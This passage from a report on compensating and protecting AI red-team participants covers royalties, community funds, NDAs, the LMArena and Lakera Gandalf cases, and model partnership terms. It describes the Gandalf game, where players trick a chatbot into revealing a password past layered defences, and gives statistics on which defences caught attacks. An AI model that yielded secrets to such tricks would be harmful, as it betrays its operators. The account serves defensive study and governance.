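Suppose the health chatbot brings in $10 million in sales and makes a profit of $2 million. The developer has promised 1% of sales to the 2,000 people who tested it, so they share $100,000, or $50 each. Other rules would give very different results.

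| Rule | Total | Each contributor |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of sales | $100,000 | $50 |
| 6% of sales, as for Zembrin | $600,000 | $300 |
| 1% of profit, as the Cali Fund asks | $20,000 | $10 |
| 0.1% of sales, the Cali Fund's alternative | $10,000 | $5 |

A royalty on profit is risky for contributors, because a fast-growing company may have no profits for years. Fees would also reduce small payouts. If a $50 payment costs $10 to process, the tester receives $40. Many testers would be better off if their original pay were a few dollars an hour higher, and they would get the money sooner.

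Opponents of royalties argue that nobody can measure what one contribution is worth. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (2026) describes the same difficulty with brain recordings, where one person's data can't support an AI system but the pooled data of tens of thousands can support a very valuable one. In red teaming, overlapping findings make the problem worse. Suppose three testers find the same fault, and fixing it saves the developer $30,000. If any one of them had been absent, the other two would still have found it, so each tester seems to have added nothing, even though the three together added $30,000.

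This objection rules out a precise royalty, but a rough one is still possible. The San Council and HG&H negotiated a figure of 5% for Zembrin that both could accept, without calculating exactly how much of its value came from traditional knowledge. The three testers could likewise take equal shares, and so could the 2,000. An equal split is unfair to the nurse if she found the most dangerous fault, but the developer can reward her with a higher fee.

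A different objection is that testers should get nothing more because safety gains are open to everyone. Better advice about fasting, for example, benefits all patients, including those who tested the chatbot. This is a good argument if a charity publishes the test questions for any developer to use. It is weaker if a company keeps the questions to itself and sells a more trustworthy product as a result. The public still benefits from the safer product, but the company also gains sales, which a royalty would share with the testers.

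Royalties could also discourage testing. If ten communities each negotiated 6% of sales, the developer would owe 60%, so it would probably consult fewer of them. In 2018, 172 scientists from 35 countries argued that the biodiversity convention was having a similar effect, hindering biological research so much that it undermined conservation. A developer could avoid this problem by setting aside a single percentage of sales for all contributors to share, so that inviting another community wouldn't increase the bill.

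A royalty creates a conflict of interest too. A tester who receives a share of the chatbot's sales has a reason to keep quiet about a fault that might delay its release. Her $50 is unlikely to tempt her, but a patients' organisation that expected the whole $100,000 might hesitate to report the fault. A fixed contribution would remove that temptation, but the community would not receive more if the chatbot sold very well.

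### Community funds

Paying into a fund makes more sense than sending 2,000 testers small payments. With $100,000, the developer could give each tester $50, or it could pay for a diabetes nurse, at $100 an hour, to spend half an hour with each of 2,000 patients before Ramadan. A fund also reaches people who can't use the chatbot, and it doesn't require anyone to work out the value of a single prompt.

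However, somebody has to decide who belongs to the community, and the case of the rooibos farmers shows how this can go wrong. Deciding who may speak for Muslims with diabetes is much harder than listing 2,000 testers. A fund could reduce the problem by paying for services that any patient can use, whichever organisation they belong to. Its board could include some of the testers, publish its accounts and review who qualifies every few years. These measures would not satisfy a group that rejects the board altogether.

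The money should also go directly to the community's organisations. At Venkatasubramanian and colleagues' workshop, participants complained that research funding usually goes to people with academic credentials, who then control the project. Researchers there said the US National Science Foundation has established ways to pay students but places more restrictions on paying community partners. If a university received the developer's $100,000 on the patients' behalf, the patients might need its permission to spend the money.

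A continuing income may matter more to some communities than a single payment. *Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander populations in genomic research* gives the example of the Kani people in India, who receive half of the licence fees and royalties from a drug based on their knowledge of a fruit. With such an income, a community can plan ahead and hire its own experts, including negotiators for the next agreement.

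### The power to withhold

Contributors usually get a share because the other side needs something from them. In the 2000s, Indonesia stopped sending avian flu virus samples to the World Health Organization (WHO) because companies in rich countries used such samples to develop vaccines, which those countries had largely reserved for themselves. The WHO objected that this endangered everyone, but after four years of negotiations, governments agreed on a new framework in 2011. Companies and laboratories that receive flu samples must now sign a contract with the WHO that provides benefits to other countries, such as an annual payment that helps them prepare for pandemics. Schroeder found no reports of a country withholding samples in protest since then.

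Dalal and colleagues apply the same idea to AI, using what Vincent and colleagues call data leverage. People who supply data can supply less, stop supplying it, send it to a competitor or deliberately spoil it. Dalal and colleagues suggest that researchers explain this power to contributors and set a fair price by asking what a developer would pay to prevent such a disruption.

A single red teamer has almost no leverage, since the developer can hire somebody else. A whole community has more, but less than Indonesia had when it held samples of a dangerous virus that scientists couldn't get elsewhere. If the patients' group at one mosque refuses to test the chatbot, the developer can ask another mosque, pay individual patients or tell a language model to imitate them. The results might be worse, but the developer may not notice. The rooibos industry negotiated only when it risked losing its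 licence. A law requiring developers to consult affected communities before releasing a health chatbot would give the patients' group similar leverage.

Withholding findings also has a moral limit. If the group already knows about the bad gliclazide advice and keeps quiet until the developer agrees to a royalty, its own members could have dangerously low blood sugar in the meantime. It would do better to negotiate before testing starts. It can then put pressure on the developer without hiding a known danger, by refusing to recruit testers or to let the developer advertise the group's involvement.

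## Commercial use and control of what participants produce

If the patients' group at the mosque negotiates before testing starts, the discussion will cover both money and the developer's wish to keep and reuse what members write. Commercial use means using participants' prompts, ratings or findings to build, improve or sell a product. Most participants would welcome some of these uses, such as correcting the advice about gliclazide, but other uses might surprise them.

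### What an exercise produces

The diabetes nurse's work gave the developer prompts, transcripts, a risk rating, a note on the danger and a new test set. The note helps engineers fix the fault. The developer can use the prompts and ratings to train a filter that detects dangerous answers, and the transcripts, paired with corrected answers, to train the chatbot itself. It can use the test set to check later versions or publish it as a benchmark. It could also sell the questions, or a testing service that uses them.

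| Use | Would the nurse expect it? | Does it need separate consent? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing the chatbot she tested | Yes | No |
| Training that chatbot or its filters | Probably, if the invitation mentions it | No, if the developer told her beforehand |
| Testing later versions | Probably | No |
| Training an unrelated product | No | Yes |
| Building a public benchmark | Only if the organisers mention it | Yes, because strangers will read her words |
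| Selling her prompts or a service that uses them | No | Yes |
| Publishing the findings | Perhaps | Yes, for her name or anything that identifies her |

Uses that change who benefits or who sees the material need separate consent. A nurse who agreed to help make one health chatbot safer has not agreed to improve a marketing tool, even if the same company makes it. This is a judgment about fairness, and the law may require less.

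A benchmark made from red-team prompts can also mislead. Singh and colleagues point out that red teamers look for weak spots, so their prompts don't measure how often a model fails in normal use. A rival chatbot could do badly on the nurse's questions about fasting and still be safer overall.

People who test a chatbot through an ordinary account may have unknowingly agreed to let the developer reuse their chats. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) analysed the privacy policies of six US developers. All six appeared to train on users' chats by default, and some kept the chats indefinitely. A teacher who tests a homework assistant on her own initiative may therefore be giving training data to the company she is criticising.

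### Ownership, licences and confidentiality

Public terms differ widely in how much control they leave participants over what they produce. OpenAI's *Hackathon terms* (2022) covered software, datasets and other contest entries. OpenAI's call for the Red Teaming Network set out confidentiality rules for paid experts. Arena's *Terms of Use Agreement* (2026) covers a website where volunteers compare AI models. Lakera's *Privacy Policy* (2024) covers Gandalf, an online game in which players attack a chatbot.

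| Activity | Who owns the material | What the company may do | What the participant may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI hackathon | The entrant | Copy, display and distribute it forever without paying | Use it elsewhere |
| OpenAI Red Teaming Network | Not specified in the call | Decide which confidential findings to publish | Publish other research |
| Arena | The user | Earn money from it forever and pass that right on | Use it, but not sell the models' answers |
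| Gandalf | Not specified in the policy | Improve its services, develop new ones and do research | In the EU, ask for the erasure of personal data |

None of these terms requires participants to assign their rights, which means transferring ownership to the company. If the nurse assigned her rights, she might need the developer's permission to reuse her own prompts. Under a non-exclusive licence, she would keep her rights and the developer could also use the prompts.

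But ownership can be worth very little. Arena users own both their prompts and the models' answers, yet they must not sell the answers, and they give Arena a perpetual, irrevocable licence to earn revenue from both. Arena may also use the material in marketing, and the companies that supply the models may use it to improve their products.

Copyright also protects wording, not ideas. The valuable part of the nurse's finding is that the chatbot gives dangerous advice about gliclazide during Ramadan, and anyone who knows this can write new prompts to test for it. A developer that wants to control the finding itself needs a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which limits what a participant may say about the system or the work.

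Members of OpenAI's network worked under such a nondisclosure agreement (NDA). OpenAI pointed out that it had published many red-team findings in blog posts and in system cards, which describe a model's known risks. OpenAI chose which findings to publish. The NDA for its 2026 biological bounty was at least as strict.

Participants usually have little control over credit or withdrawal. Arena may refer to contributors in publications by an anonymous identifier, which protects their privacy but won't help their careers. Its licence is irrevocable, so closing an account doesn't end it.

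### How LMArena became a business

Arena, formerly LMArena, began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena uses the votes to produce a public ranking. Few visitors are red teaming, but they write prompts and judge answers without pay, much like volunteers at a public testing event.

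AI developers were receiving private data from the site before the company existed. The March 2024 policy of LMSYS (2024), the research group then running the site, allowed a developer to test an unreleased model under a false name and receive the model's rating and a sample of up to 20% of the votes.

LMArena's founders set up a company in April 2025. In its announcement, LMArena promised to stay neutral and open, and admitted that it hadn't "fully worked out the business model". That September, it launched AI Evaluations, a paid service that uses the community's feedback to analyse models for developers and other businesses. Customers also receive samples of the feedback. By then the site had over three million monthly users and had recorded more than 250 million conversations.

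Arena's annualised revenue rose from $30 million in December 2025 to $100 million by June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* (2026). Customers pay for what they use, so revenue could also fall quickly. Investors valued the company at nearly $2 billion in January 2026.

In return, users can still read the ranking for free, see the part of its data that Arena publishes, and try models before their release. Arena also discloses in its *FAQ* that conversations may go into public datasets and private evaluations, without details that identify the user. The company shares conversation data with developers of unreleased models to help improve those models, under its policy *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), updated that April. The policy no longer gives a 20% limit.

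Disclosure helps only if people notice it. Arena's chief executive has said that many people still think of Arena as something like an open-source project and don't realise it makes money. People who voted in 2023 were helping a university project. Many may have been happy to help a company too, but they couldn't have known they would help one.

Selling evaluations also gives Arena a financial interest in the companies it ranks. It promises to treat every model the same, whoever pays. Even without favouritism, developers that test more may gain an advantage. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that companies with proprietary models tended to score higher, and that scores appeared to rise with the number of models a company released and the number of comparisons they appeared in. Better models explain part of this pattern, but extra testing may also help a company choose its best version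 or adapt it to what Arena's voters like.

Some of LMArena's data is useful for red teaming. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that LMArena supplied developers with research datasets they could use to map jailbreaking tactics. Arena's current terms forbid users from trying to create offensive output, so a volunteer could break the rules by writing a jailbreak and still provide useful data.

### Attacks written for a game

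In May 2023, Lakera, a security company founded in Switzerland, released Gandalf, an online game in which players try to trick a chatbot into revealing a secret password. Higher levels add stronger defences, such as a second model that checks the conversation for signs of an attack. Players must enter the correct password to reach the next level, so Lakera learns who succeeded without paying anyone to check.

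Lakera staff reported in *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) that more than a million players had submitted over 40 million prompts and password guesses, and had played for a combined total of more than 25 years, or about 219,000 hours. Paying testers $20 an hour for that time would have cost about $4.4 million. Hired testers might have repeated each other less and needed fewer hours, but few companies could have afforded to hire so many people.

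Lakera used the attacks in its business. In July 2024, *Lakera snags $20 million to prevent business Gen AI apps from going haywire* (Goldman, 2024) reported that the game produced a live database of threats, which helped keep the company's security software up to date. In September 2025, Check Point (2025), a much larger security company, announced that it had agreed to buy Lakera. Check Point advertised Lakera's platform as "powered by Gandalf's 80 million-plus adversarial patterns".

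The players' work had commercial value, though it's unclear how much. Lakera also had to build the game, pay for the models and turn millions of attacks into a product. The players got a free game and learned something about AI security.

A careful player could have found out about the commercial use. Under its privacy policy of December 2024, Lakera records what players type and may use information about them to improve its services or develop new ones. It may also share personal data with any company that buys Lakera. Because that version dates from 2024, it isn't evidence of what players agreed to in 2023. Lakera's *Terms of service* (2023) covers only the company's main website and has no clause on who owns players' prompts. Lakera could have been much clearer by telling players on the game's opening screen that it uses their attacks to improve the security software it sells.

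### Openly released data

Lakera gave away some of the data from a version of the game it ran in October and November 2024, which assigned players to different models and defences at random. Pfister and colleagues released about 279,000 prompts from 15,448 players, after removing prompts in which they detected personal data. This was less than 1% of the 40 million prompts and guesses, but other companies can learn from it. For example, only 14.5% of the attacks in one analysis triggered all three defences tested, so combining defences catches more. Ending a session after three suspicious messages stopped 75% of the attacks that had slipped past defences judging each message separately.

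The dataset's licence forbids using it to attack a system without the owner's consent. Lakera could therefore limit how third parties used the players' prompts, but the players had no similar control over Lakera's use of them.

Academic researchers have used a game to build a dataset for other researchers. *Tensor Trust* (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2024) presents more than 563,000 attacks and 118,000 defences, all written by players. Anthropic published nearly 39,000 attacks from its 2022 crowdworker study, and the organisers of the DEF CON event also released an open dataset. Weidinger and colleagues drew on such data when they compared STAR with earlier exercises.

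Releasing the data openly keeps one company from holding all the benefits, but it doesn't prevent commercial use, since a security company can usually download the data as easily as a student can. Participants also lose the chance to withdraw their contributions, because nobody can recall every copy.

Zuri, a community-college student who took part at DEF CON, told Singh and colleagues that she valued the open evaluation and the chance to change who holds power over AI. But she worried that people might give away personal information without knowing or consenting, and that behind the scenes the companies were "just harvesting data". An open dataset would let her check what the organisers had kept, but anyone else could read it too.

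### What confidentiality costs

Contract red teamers often told Singh and colleagues that NDAs discouraged their public advocacy. They sometimes withheld a safety problem from the company that had hired them so that they could speak about it more freely, because writing about a problem they had already discussed under the contract might break the agreement.

Strict NDAs should worry developers as well as the public. Suppose the nurse suspects from her clinic work that chatbots give bad advice about fasting, and wants to warn other nurses in a professional journal. A strict NDA gives her a reason to test something else and save her best question for the article. The developer will then release the chatbot with a fault that its own tester could have reported.

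The interviews can't show how often this happens, but the mechanism is plausible for anyone whose other work depends on speaking publicly. It matters less for crowdworkers who don't plan to publish.

Confidentiality is even harder to accept when the company doesn't report back, and companies rarely did so with the consultants in the same study. A tester who hears nothing can't tell whether patients are still at risk, and she may not be free to ask publicly.

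### Why developers want control

Developers have good reasons to keep some things secret. The practitioners Singh and colleagues interviewed broadly accepted confidentiality agreements because they let developers share unfinished models with outsiders. A rival could learn a lot from an early version, and a fault that a tester finds in it may be gone before launch. The case for secrecy largely disappears once the product is public, so it can't justify keeping every finding secret indefinitely.

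Working attacks are a more lasting problem. A prompt that gets a model to explain how to make a biological weapon is dangerous if it becomes public. Companies can often patch ordinary software, but Zhì, the tester who complained about untrained red teamers, told Singh and colleagues that AI models have "no such thing as the definitive patch". A variant of the prompt may still work on the next version or on another company's model.

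That is a strong argument for withholding the prompt, but a developer can usually reveal that a fault exists without explaining how to exploit it. The argument hardly applies to the nurse's finding, because criminals gain very little from knowing that a chatbot gives bad advice about gliclazide, while patients who know it can ask a clinician instead.

Compulsory disclosure could also make testing worse. Singh and colleagues cite cases from military and cybersecurity red teaming in which organisations manipulated an exercise to avoid embarrassment, for example by taking certain machines offline beforehand. An AI developer could do the same by telling testers to look only where it expects no problems. Publishing the instructions with the findings, as Feffer and colleagues recommend, would make this easier to spot.

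Developers need to reuse findings. If a nurse who wrote test questions had to approve every new test that used them, the developer might have to drop her questions once it could no longer reach her, and an old fault could return unnoticed. Developers also have good reason to keep some questions private. Once a test is public, a developer can train a model on it, and the model may then pass without becoming safer. The developer could publish half the questions as examples and keep the other half for testing.

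### Between secrecy and full disclosure

Delaying publication addresses many of these concerns. Gray Swan normally forbids contest participants to discuss or share jailbreaks until it has awarded all the prizes for that challenge. Computer security has a similar custom called coordinated disclosure, in which the person who finds a flaw tells the system's owner first and allows time to fix it before making it public.

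The delay before testers can publish should end on a fixed date. If it lasts until the developer has completely fixed the fault, and no complete fix exists, they may never be able to publish. A fixed delay can still be too long, so it needs an exception for urgent warnings. If the patients' group reports the gliclazide advice a month before Ramadan and has to wait 90 days, it can't publish until about a month after the fast has ended.

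Limits on use can be just as simple. *Terms and Privacy*, a set of terms for an AI service, gives the provider a limited licence to use people's material to run, secure and improve the service. The material goes into a separate data-sharing scheme only if users explicitly opt in. A red-teaming agreement could similarly allow participants' work to be used for fixing and testing by default, and let them choose separately whether to allow other uses.

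Such limits are difficult to enforce. A patients' group can't inspect a company's training data, and a model that gives good answers about fasting may have learned from many sources. The developer could keep a record of every dataset that contains the group's questions and let an outside auditor check it. This would add some cost, but a developer can't honestly promise to limit its use of the material unless it keeps track of where the material is used.

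A duty to report back is easier to meet, because the developer has to rerun its tests anyway. The developer should tell participants more than whether it fixed a fault, since many fixes are partial. The nurse got the bad advice in six of her ten attempts. If the new version still gives it once in ten attempts, the developer should tell her so. The developer may decide to leave a fault unfixed, but it should explain why.

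One governance expert went further, telling Singh and colleagues that OpenAI shouldn't start training GPT-5 until it had responded appropriately to what red teamers found in GPT-4. This rule would make findings much harder to ignore, but a company that decided for itself what counts as appropriate could easily satisfy it.

The right to refuse works best before the developer uses the material. Afterward, the developer can delete the nurse's prompts from its test sets and leave them out of future training, but removing their influence from a finished model is much harder and might mean retraining it from scratch. Removing names can also make withdrawal harder, because the developer may no longer know which prompts are hers. The patients' group could solve this by giving each member a random code and keeping the list that matches codes to names itself.

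### Model terms for a community partnership

The terms below are for the invented partnership between the patients' group and the health chatbot's developer. They leave payment and any share of later profits to a separate agreement, and a lawyer would have to adapt them to local law.

| Clause | What it settles |
|---|---|
| 1. Members keep the rights to what they write. The developer may use it to fix and test its health products. | Ownership and ordinary reuse. The group can give the same questions to other developers. |
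| 2. The developer needs written consent from the group and the members concerned before it sells the material, publishes it or trains an unrelated product on it. It also needs the group's consent to mention the partnership in advertising. Nobody loses pay by refusing. | Which uses need a separate decision, and the right to refuse them. |
| 3. Members keep unreleased features secret until the product's release. | Protection from rivals, with a clear end. |
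| 4. The group may publish its findings 90 days after reporting them, but leaves out prompts that would help someone cause serious harm. | Delayed publication and the danger of working attacks. |
| 5. The group may immediately warn patients about a danger in a product that is already public. | Urgent risks during the 90 days. |
| 6. Within 60 days, the developer reports what it did about each finding, with failure rates before and after any change. If it did nothing, it gives its reasons. | Reporting back, including on partial fixes. |
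| 7. Each member chooses whether publications give their name, a pseudonym or neither. | Credit and privacy. |
| 8. Members may withdraw their material at any time. The developer deletes it from test sets and future training data, but doesn't have to retrain existing models. | Withdrawal, and its practical limit. |
| 9. The terms bind anyone who buys the developer or receives the material. Changes need both sides' agreement. | Sales of the company and later changes of policy. |
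| 10. An independent clinician whom both sides have chosen settles disputes about clauses 4 and 5. | Who decides what is dangerous. |

The developer would probably object most to clause 5. A mistaken warning could frighten patients away from useful advice, so the group should repeat the question and consult a pharmacist before it warns anyone. It shouldn't need the developer's permission, because the developer has a financial reason to wait.

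Clause 9 addresses what happened at LMArena and Lakera, where the organisation that collected the material changed its business or its owner. Companies also usually reserve the right to change their terms. Arena can amend its agreement at its sole discretion, and the organiser of GSMA's *Gen AI Red Team Challenge*, a contest run by the mobile phone industry's association, can change the judging criteria without notice. A developer with one community partner can negotiate each change with that partner, which is hardly possible for a website with millions of users.

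A small group would still struggle to take a large company to court, but it could make the licence in clause 1 lapse if the developer misses a report or uses the material without consent. The developer would then have to remove the questions from its tests, which gives it a practical reason to comply. Removing them might leave patients less protected, so the group should first give the developer a month to fix the breach.

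The group also can't consent to everything on its members' behalf. One member may have described collapsing from low blood sugar in front of her children. The group's leaders might want to publish her account to persuade other patients to see a doctor before fasting. Under clause 2, the developer couldn't publish it without her consent, and the group should promise her the same.
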